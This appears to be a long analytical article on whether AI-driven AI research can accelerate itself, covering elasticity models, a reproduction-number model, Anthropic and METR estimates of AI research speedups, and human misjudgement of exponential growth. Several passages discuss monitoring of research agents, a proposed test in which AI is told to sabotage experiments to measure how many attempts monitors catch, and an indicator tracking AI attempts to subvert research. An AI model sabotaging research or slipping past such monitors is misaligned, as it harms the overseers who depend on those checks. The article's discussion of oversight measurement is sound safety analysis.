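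The mathematician I.J. Good described the loop in its extreme form in 1965. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". His argument does not rule out that the gains shrink with each new machine, which may happen if improvements become harder to find. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the second manages 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, no machine will be more than about 21% better than the first.

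In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which progress would speed up by itself. They note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. A laboratory could therefore automate all of its research and still see progress slow down. Progress could also speed up well before full automation. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR faults Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for overlooking this possibility in a risk report of February 2026.

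Experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants thought it possible and extremely dangerous, while others saw AI-assisted research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Multiply along each loop, then add the loops

Cunningham and colleagues build their model from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of about 700.

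Two loops connect today's efficiency to tomorrow's improvements. The first is direct, since past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. The second, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core loop, runs through the models. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. To get the strength of a loop, multiply the elasticities along it. To get the total, add the loops:

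total = (efficiency → discovery) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → discovery)

The total is the exponent p from the growth equation in the opening section. If it is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises even when the number of researchers and amount of computing power stay fixed.

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.2%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, and adding the direct elasticity gives a total of 0.7. When efficiency doubles, discovery becomes 62% faster, but the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by 19%. If models become twice as useful to researchers, so that the 0.2 rises to 0.4, the total is 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 7%.

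Nobody can measure all these elasticities separately, so Cunningham and colleagues combined staff, computing power for experiments and AI labour into one quantity, research effort. The condition can then be written as a product of three terms:

return to research × (capability → research effort) × (efficiency → capability) > 1

The return to research is how much efficiency grows in the long run for each 1% of extra research effort. It includes the direct loop, so the return is low in fields where ideas quickly get harder to find.

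### 15% needed, 9% estimated

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI calculates it by combining the results of many benchmarks into one score, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. One unit is a small step, such as the increase from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

They estimated two of the three terms. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, which gives a return to research of 1. Across Epoch AI's models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 units each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms), or by 4.5 units each time it doubles. They assumed that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in computing power. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if one more ECI unit raises research effort by more than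 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Nobody has measured that third term directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from two dates. When Anthropic released its coding agent alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In the 2026 document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 units is about 9% per unit. On these figures, the loop exists but is too weak to speed up by itself.

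The fourfold gain is probably too high. METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys, and technical workers in another METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 units, a twofold gain is about 4% per unit. Research also speeds up by less than staff do, because it needs computing power too. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as one estimate of the cost of training models suggests, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3% per unit.

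But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the entire fourfold improvement came with the last nine or ten units and none with the first six or seven, the recent figure would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Their paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the 15% figure depends on which one is right. The table shows the recalculated figure for each estimate, with the other assumptions unchanged.

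| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | Initial training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
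| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. The threshold also depends on how fast research effort grows, and the newest evidence on that suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return is lower than 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

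The calculation therefore helps identify what to measure, but it is only weak evidence about which side of the threshold the industry is on. It also leaves out the financial loop, in which better models earn revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to be slower. Including it would reduce how much the core loop must contribute to reach the threshold, but outside investors still pay for much of the spending, and the growth they fund is driven from outside the loop.

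The loop can have a large effect even below the threshold. If the three terms multiply to 0.6, roughly what 9% implies, the formula for a gain below 1 applies. Algorithmic progress would then eventually settle at about two and a half times its speed without feedback, assuming training compute stays fixed and other outside inputs grow steadily.

### Accelerations that stall

Elasticities can change, so a total above 1 today may not stay above 1 next year. Cunningham and colleagues describe temporary "growth spurts" that could occur if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model has two steps that each cost $50 million, and that AI can make only the second one cheaper. As AI repeatedly halves the cost of that step, the total falls from $100 million to $75 million, then $62.5 million, then about $56 million. Overall efficiency can't more than double, however quickly the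 second step improves, because the first step still costs $50 million.

Some steps can also improve only so much. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as whether a code change makes a program faster, and least where they are hard to check, such as whether a new model architecture is better, which may become clear only at full scale.

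For the same reason, they think progress is more likely to accelerate in a narrow set of skills than in a broad one in the near term. A model could get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work that is harder to score. The loop would still run, because it depends only on the skills that improve algorithms. The rest of the economy might change little until an advance in those skills happened to produce a method that also worked elsewhere.

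### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by a different route. His reproduction number is

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a further unit of AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that potential (between 0 and 1) that survives testing, review, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder with each unit of progress. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, R is 0.75. If the laboratory then improves its testing and review so that χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2, although the model is no better.

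Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so an R above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration, as does a total above 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' model. The main difference is that Burtsev's model includes the delay before an improvement starts to help with research.

The formula for R doesn't include the speed of research. If a company doubles its staff and computing power, the benefits of feedback arrive twice as fast, but so do the harder problems, and the balance between them stays the same. With enough people and chips, progress can therefore be very fast even when R is far below 1.

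Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback to show how differently such systems can behave. In his simulations, progress has a ceiling that current methods can't pass, and research gets harder as progress nears it. Without feedback, AI gets halfway to the ceiling in 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys about human-level AI.

| Feedback strength a | Highest value of R | Years to get halfway to the ceiling | Further years to reach 80% |
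|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback matters in the second row even though R never gets near 1. In the third row, R barely passes 1 and falls back below it before AI is halfway to the ceiling, yet the later stage takes 12 years instead of 72. These results are only illustrations because nobody has measured a, χ or σ. R always ends up below 1 in these simulations because problems become too hard near a fixed ceiling. A new architecture or training method could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

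### Why the threshold can pass unnoticed

When R first rises above 1, progress doesn't suddenly speed up. Suppose research is getting harder at a rate that would lower its productivity by 20% a year without feedback, and an improvement takes six months to start helping with research. If R is 1.1, a small percentage lead in capability takes about 38 years to double, which no benchmark could distinguish from ordinary progress.

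Faster research makes the acceleration more visible, but only up to a point, because each improvement still has to pass through the development cycle before it can help produce the next one. If τ is the length of that delay, the fastest possible growth rate of a small lead is

ln R / τ

This is the booksellers' doubling formula again, with R as the gain and τ as the round time. With R at 1.5, the lead takes at least about 10 months to double if the delay is six months, and at least about 5 months if the delay is three. The table shows how close the doubling time gets to these limits as research speeds up from the pace in the example above.

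| Speed of research | Doubling time, six-month delay | Doubling time, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 95 months | 89 months |
| 10 times as fast | 20 months | 14 months |
| 100 times as fast | 11 months | 6 months |
| Limit | 10 months | 5 months |

Halving the delay barely changes the doubling time at the starting pace, but nearly halves it at 100 times that pace. A rule requiring several months of testing before a company could use a new model for its own research would therefore have little effect while progress was slow, but would firmly limit its speed once it was fast.

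### How laboratories can pass the threshold together

AI companies learn from one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use many of the same tools. Burtsev shows that these exchanges can push the whole industry over the threshold even if no company would cross it on its own.

Take two identical laboratories. An improvement worth 1 unit in either of them leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 in the other. On its own, each has an R of 0.7, so any improvement would fade. Together they turn 1 unit into 1.1 in the first round and 1.21 in the second. If less than 0.3 units crossed between them, the combined number would be below 1 again. (Burtsev proves the general result for exchanges without delay.)

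In his simulation of three closely connected laboratories, each starts with an R below 1 and does research 20% more slowly than in the standard case. The later stage, from halfway to 80% of the ceiling, still takes only 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for three secretive laboratories with stronger loops of their own. The result depends on his assumption about how much the laboratories learn from one another, which nobody has measured either. But it shows a weakness in checking one company at a time, since every company could truthfully report a loop too weak to sustain itself.

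### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up the development of AI. The public has to rely mostly on AI companies for that information.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

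The rise is striking, but the index is a prototype. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It also measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the work gets done. If the tasks Claude now leads used to take 26% of total time and now take none, and everything else takes as long as before, research is only 35% faster. The gain could be larger if Claude also speeds up the remaining tasks, or smaller if supervising it takes a lot of time.

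OpenAI said that month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a claim about what the system can do, not about how much faster OpenAI's research has become. The definition also leaves out choosing research priorities, which people still do and which is the hardest part of research to check.

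A sudden rise in capability is also ambiguous evidence of a feedback loop. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's version of the ECI, considers whether the model was simply larger than its predecessors. If so, the jump came at least partly from outside the loop, and progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted the score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. But he used a Claude model for the conversion, and according to the analysis, at least one score on his chart doesn't match the public figure. His result shows that the apparent size of the jump depends heavily on the choice of scale, but it isn't reliable enough to dismiss the jump.

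### An outside estimate of 1.9 times

The most informative figure so far comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to unpublished model results, data on computing power and interviews with staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. Growth in computing power did not explain the faster improvement. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, but it also considered that share very uncertain.

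METR named several reasons to treat the estimate with caution. It relies on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

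Still, this is much better evidence than a survey. In informal polls on Slack, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Even if they were right about individual tasks, the company's overall pace had only about doubled.

A loop below the threshold can also double the pace. Anthropic's researchers mostly use Claude as an assistant, and much of the speed-up may come from their adopting it widely within a single year. Running thousands of agents also takes computing power. A company that moves chips from other uses to its agents gets more research done, but in Cunningham and colleagues' model this is an increase in an input, even if total computing power grows no faster than before. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the pace kept rising after adoption was complete and without such an increase. METR saw signs that AI's independent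 contributions might soon become more important, which would strengthen the loop. Repeating the estimate a year later with the same method, and recording how much computing power went to the agents, would help distinguish a one-time increase in pace from continuing acceleration.

### People and chips as bottlenecks

When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part determines the overall pace, which programmers call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this problem because Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint.

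A later study by the company, described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. If people responded instantly, the same sessions could in principle take a fifth of the time. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

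In Burtsev's terms, all this waiting lowers χ. A company can raise χ by organising reviews better or by reviewing less. Reviewing less is cheaper and quicker, but it strengthens the loop while weakening the checks on it. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

Computing power may be a harder limit, because a company can't get more of it by reorganising. Researchers test most ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments. If AI supplies ten times as much research labour but the chips can't run more experiments, most of the new ideas may have to wait to be tested.

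How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Suppose salaries account for a third of research costs and chips for the rest, and AI multiplies the labour by ten. If every idea needs a fixed number of experiments, output doesn't rise. If labour and experiments are perfect substitutes, output quadruples. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists often use for cases in between, it slightly more than doubles. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, earlier tried to find out which case is closest by studying how companies respond when the relative prices of labour and computing power change, but their results were inconclusive.

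One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A laboratory that could reliably discard weak ideas before testing them would get more from the same chips. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but this helps less if experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do.

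The loop through revenue is another way around the bottleneck, but it depends on building data centres, which is slow and increasingly unpopular. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

Another problem is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Reality is probably less extreme, but if part of the effect holds, the 15% threshold is too low when computing power stops growing, because it was calculated on the assumption that better algorithms always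 work as well as more chips.

Data could also run short. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of web text and costly material for later stages of training. Other researchers argue that most new algorithms let developers get more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

METR's estimate suggests that these bottlenecks didn't stop AI from speeding up research in 2026. But computing power was growing quickly that year, so the estimate can't show how far the loop would go with a fixed number of chips, which is the case the bottleneck argument is about.

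### Fourteen proposed indicators

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that companies, governments and independent groups could use to track the automation of AI research. Some cover how much of the research is automated, and others cover how fast it progresses or how well people can oversee it. The table shows seven of them.

| Measurement | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
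| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Potential for automation before companies use it | Real research is messier, and models soon reach the top score |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | Faster algorithmic progress | May require training and testing extra models |
| How researchers spend their time | What people still do, including oversight | Needs tracking software that staff find acceptable |
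| How companies divide their computing power | A shift towards running AI researchers | Needs a system to classify each use |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Replacement of staff by machines | Companies would have to calculate and report it |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of oversight | Whether checking keeps up with output | Needs a record of who or what checked each piece of work |
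| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | Needs an agreed definition and reliable detection |

Only the first kind is described as a leading indicator, and companies already publish it most often. Chan and colleagues warn that test scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. They recommend combining measurements. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, that is more worrying than either change alone.

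They also propose testing oversight directly. In a sealed copy of its research environment, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, then count how many attempts its monitors caught. Anthropic's published monitoring figures don't measure this catch rate. In August its monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 agent decisions, which could mean that the agents rarely did anything harmful or that the monitor missed most of the harmful things they did. Independent evaluators might be able to find out. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give several organisations access to its systems and data comparable to its own employees'.

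None of the 14 measurements has a threshold for action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that counts of past defects are lagging indicators. It notes that Anthropic has published several metrics of this kind without proposing thresholds that would trigger limits.

In both models, the natural threshold is a loop strength of 1. Several of the proposed measurements would help estimate that strength. The fall in computing power needed for a given result shows how fast efficiency is growing, and the spending figures show how fast research effort is growing. But none of them isolates how much one more unit of capability adds to research, which is the least certain number.

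Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure it. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare their progress. If the models were only one ECI unit apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 15% gain from a 9% gain, which would be hard with a few dozen teams working on different problems. With models five units apart, the same rates would compound to gains of about 100% and 54%, a difference much easier to detect. The company could repeat the trial with each new model to see whether the gain per unit was rising.

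## Why forecasts of compounding growth miss, in both directions

Nobody has measured the feedback in AI research well enough to calculate its future effect, so many forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend. People who do this by eye usually underestimate compounding growth by a wide margin. Growth that will soon slow looks almost the same as growth that won't, so people who use a formula can overestimate just as badly.

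### How far people underestimate

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, one value per year, and asked them to predict the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

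The participants did multiply, but by too little. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that people's answers typically reflect less than a fifth of the true exponent. In this example, that means multiplying by about 1.2 a year, which gives roughly 400. Asking for one year at a time didn't help, because people applied the same small multiplier at every step.

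In an experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, students underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. The 128 psychology students were given curves with three, five or seven points marked along the same stretch. For a curve that rose from 3 to 148, the correct extrapolation was about 8,100. The model fitted to the students' answers gives about 780 for three points, 440 for five and 320 for seven. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring values, which get smaller as the points get closer together.

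The same mistake appears in household finance. US surveys in the 1970s and 1980s asked people to estimate the total repayment on a $1,000 purchase paid off in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that implied. Someone who guesses $1,200 might answer 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the debt every month and so owes much less than $1,000 for most of the year.

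*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with stronger exponential growth bias borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other characteristics. They also had lower net worth, though not more long-term debt relative to income, according to a summary in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015). These are correlations, so the bias may not have caused the borrowing. In later work, Stango and Zinman found signs that requiring lenders to disclose the interest rate can stop them from exploiting the bias, if regulators enforce the rule.

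### What reduced the error

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) report three online studies they ran with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US Covid-19 cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. They thought cases were growing steadily rather than exponentially.

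In the second study, a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days made people's guesses more accurate. In the third, participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. One group first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and its final predictions were 173% higher than those made without this step. Both the reminder and the intermediate guesses also increased support for social distancing.

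Intermediate steps had not helped with the number series in 1975, probably because participants had to work out the multiplier themselves. Those in the Covid study already had it and only needed to double the number five times.

The way growth is described also affects forecasts. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described the same epidemics to some people by daily growth rate and to others by doubling time. The correct answers are based on 974 cases growing for 30 days.

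| Description of the growth | Share of people with biased answers | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

People were even worse at judging the benefit of slowing the spread. Cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent about 986,000 cases, but the median answer was 8,600. When growth was described in doubling times instead, the median answer was 82,000, still less than a tenth of the correct figure. If this holds for other reinforcing loops, people will undervalue measures that lower the gain early.

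How growth is presented affects how much people underestimate it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted the course of epidemics from charts. They underestimated most when the vertical scale was linear and the epidemic was well advanced, and came closer when the scale was logarithmic. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reduced the error by showing the inverse of the series, which fell instead of rising, as if a town reported land per resident instead of residents per square kilometre. Even then, only about a quarter of people answered correctly when they saw the series as numbers.

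### METR's time horizon

A forecast of AI progress needs a measure that stays comparable for years. Scores on a single test rarely do, because models soon reach the top. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

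1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead.
2. It runs the model six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

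chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and s is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

The tasks used to measure a model's time horizon are self-contained, and a program can score the results. The people whose times set the task lengths are new to the material, so someone familiar with it would usually be faster. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do half of what an employee does in that time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance on every task.

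### One series, three doubling times

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which depends heavily on where the line starts. The table uses figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last two columns extend each line for one year from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the highest in that edition.

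| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon a year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

All three lines use the same measurements, yet the fastest one-year projection is almost five times the slowest. A long window includes years when progress may have had different causes, while a short one contains so few models that a single unusual result can change the slope. Even within one window, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or growth of about 5 to 11 times a year.

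The choice of tasks also changes the slope. For the January edition, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although none of these models had changed. METR considers the new collection better but says it measures a slightly different trend. Later fits, which Poleg reproduces on a data dashboard, give about 188 days for the whole series and 129 since 2023.

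### METR's warnings about its longest measurements

The newest models matter most to a forecast, but their horizons are the hardest to measure. In the January edition, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had times from people who had done them. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

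METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the calculation lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Correcting for possible errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

A 30% reduction applied equally to all models would delay a forecast by only about two months at a doubling time of 131 days. But the error mainly inflates the newest values, which is a bigger problem because it makes the whole trend look steeper. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a researcher who helped develop the measure complains that many people overstate its precision.

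### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On 14 January 2026, a METR staff member gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. After that estimate, the forecaster expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

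The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was weak evidence by itself. The model came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and by then the slowest of the three trends would have predicted about 7 hours and the fastest almost 10. Both figures are inside the new model's 95% interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the forecaster also knew that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and that AI agents had built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

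If 12 hours was right, the original median looked too low, since ten more months at even the slowest rate would give about 35 hours. The revised guess would require a rate close to the fastest one, which would give about 130 hours. Neither guess can be scored with METR's current tasks, because both exceed the 16-hour limit.

The original range of 15 to 40 hours covers the projections from the two longer windows, but not the one from the window with the fastest growth. The forecaster raised the median from somewhat under 20 hours to 24 because growth might have sped up. To take that possibility seriously, the forecaster would also have had to extend the range much further upward.

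### Growth that is about to slow down

Rapid growth can also mislead people into expecting more of it. Suppose that something starts at 1 and grows in proportion to its size, but can't exceed a limit K. If E is the size it would have reached without a limit, its actual size is

K · E / (K − 1 + E)

| Without a limit | With a limit of 1,000 | With a limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
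| 50 | 48 | 49.8 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 500 | 334 | 476 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |

When the unlimited curve reaches 50, the one with a limit of 1,000 is at about 48, less than 5% lower. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than double it. With measurements that imprecise, a forecaster couldn't detect the limit from a single result until the curve had reached about half of it. A series of results would show the slowdown somewhat sooner, because the doubling time lengthens as the curve nears the limit.

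Growth also reaches its limits sooner than people expect. A limit ten times higher delays the slowdown by only 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at METR's rate since 2023. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the limit is 1,000 or 10,000 can therefore still estimate when growth must slow.

The Covid studies show how easily a correct calculation can lead to a bad forecast. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March 2020. If that number had kept doubling every three days, it would have exceeded the country's population in about a month. Participants in the studies underestimated the growth so far, but anyone who corrected that mistake and kept multiplying would soon have overestimated future growth. A forecast based on the early growth of the July agents' message channel would also have been too high.

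### Can the METR data reveal a ceiling?

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a statistical reanalysis that compares four possible trends: ordinary exponential growth, two that are faster than exponential, and one that levels off. All four fit the recent models about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result (0 for failure, 1 for success). But in the forecasts, the trend that levels off almost never reaches tasks that take a person a month, while the other three all reach them eventually.

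A METR researcher objected that results going back to 2019 would favour ordinary exponential growth or something slightly faster. Adding the older models did little to separate the four versions, although it revealed a bend in the trend that no single smooth curve fits well. METR doesn't fit a curve with a ceiling, partly because early data can't show where the ceiling is, but that is no reason to assume there isn't one.

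Since the data fit more than one trend, choosing between them depends on what is causing the growth. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with scored results) takes up a sizeable part of spending on computing power. A company that devotes 1% of its computing power to this training can increase it tenfold without buying many more chips, but a company already at 50% can only double it. If this shift caused much of the recent acceleration, that growth came from a source outside the feedback loop that will soon run out.

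Planned Obsolescence gives a reason to expect the opposite. Few year-long projects are one continuous task, and teams usually split them into pieces that take days or weeks. Once agents can reliably handle two weeks of work, some agents might manage others and complete projects of almost any length. The measured horizon would then rise sharply. The forecaster doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

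Both arguments can be checked. If the first is right, growth will slow as reinforcement learning's share of computing power rises, and if the second is right, teams of agents will do much better than single agents on long projects. A forecaster who has only a fitted curve has no such predictions to check, and so gets little warning that the curve's assumptions have stopped holding.

### Which forecasting habits the evidence favours

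The best-tested way to improve these forecasts is to describe growth as a doubling time or plot it on a logarithmic scale. This makes compounding easier to grasp, but people still make large errors when they guess, so they should do the multiplication instead. A logarithmic chart also makes it very easy to extend a straight line past the point where growth must slow.

The case for modelling the loop and its limits rests more on calculation than on experiments, since none of these studies tested whether forecasters who did so were more accurate. But when several curves fit the past equally well, forecasters can choose between them only by using other information. For AI research, that includes how much computing power is available, how much of it goes to each kind of training and how much AI speeds up the work.

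A forecast range should include the different plausible trends as well as the noise around any one of them. The trends from METR's three windows alone give a range of 19 to 93 hours for a year after Claude Opus 4.5, before any allowance for measurement error, a ceiling or faster-than-exponential growth. A company could still use a range this wide to plan. Even the low end is above the 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure reliably, so the need for longer tasks was predictable in January whichever trend was right.

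## Early-warning indicators that apply to any loop

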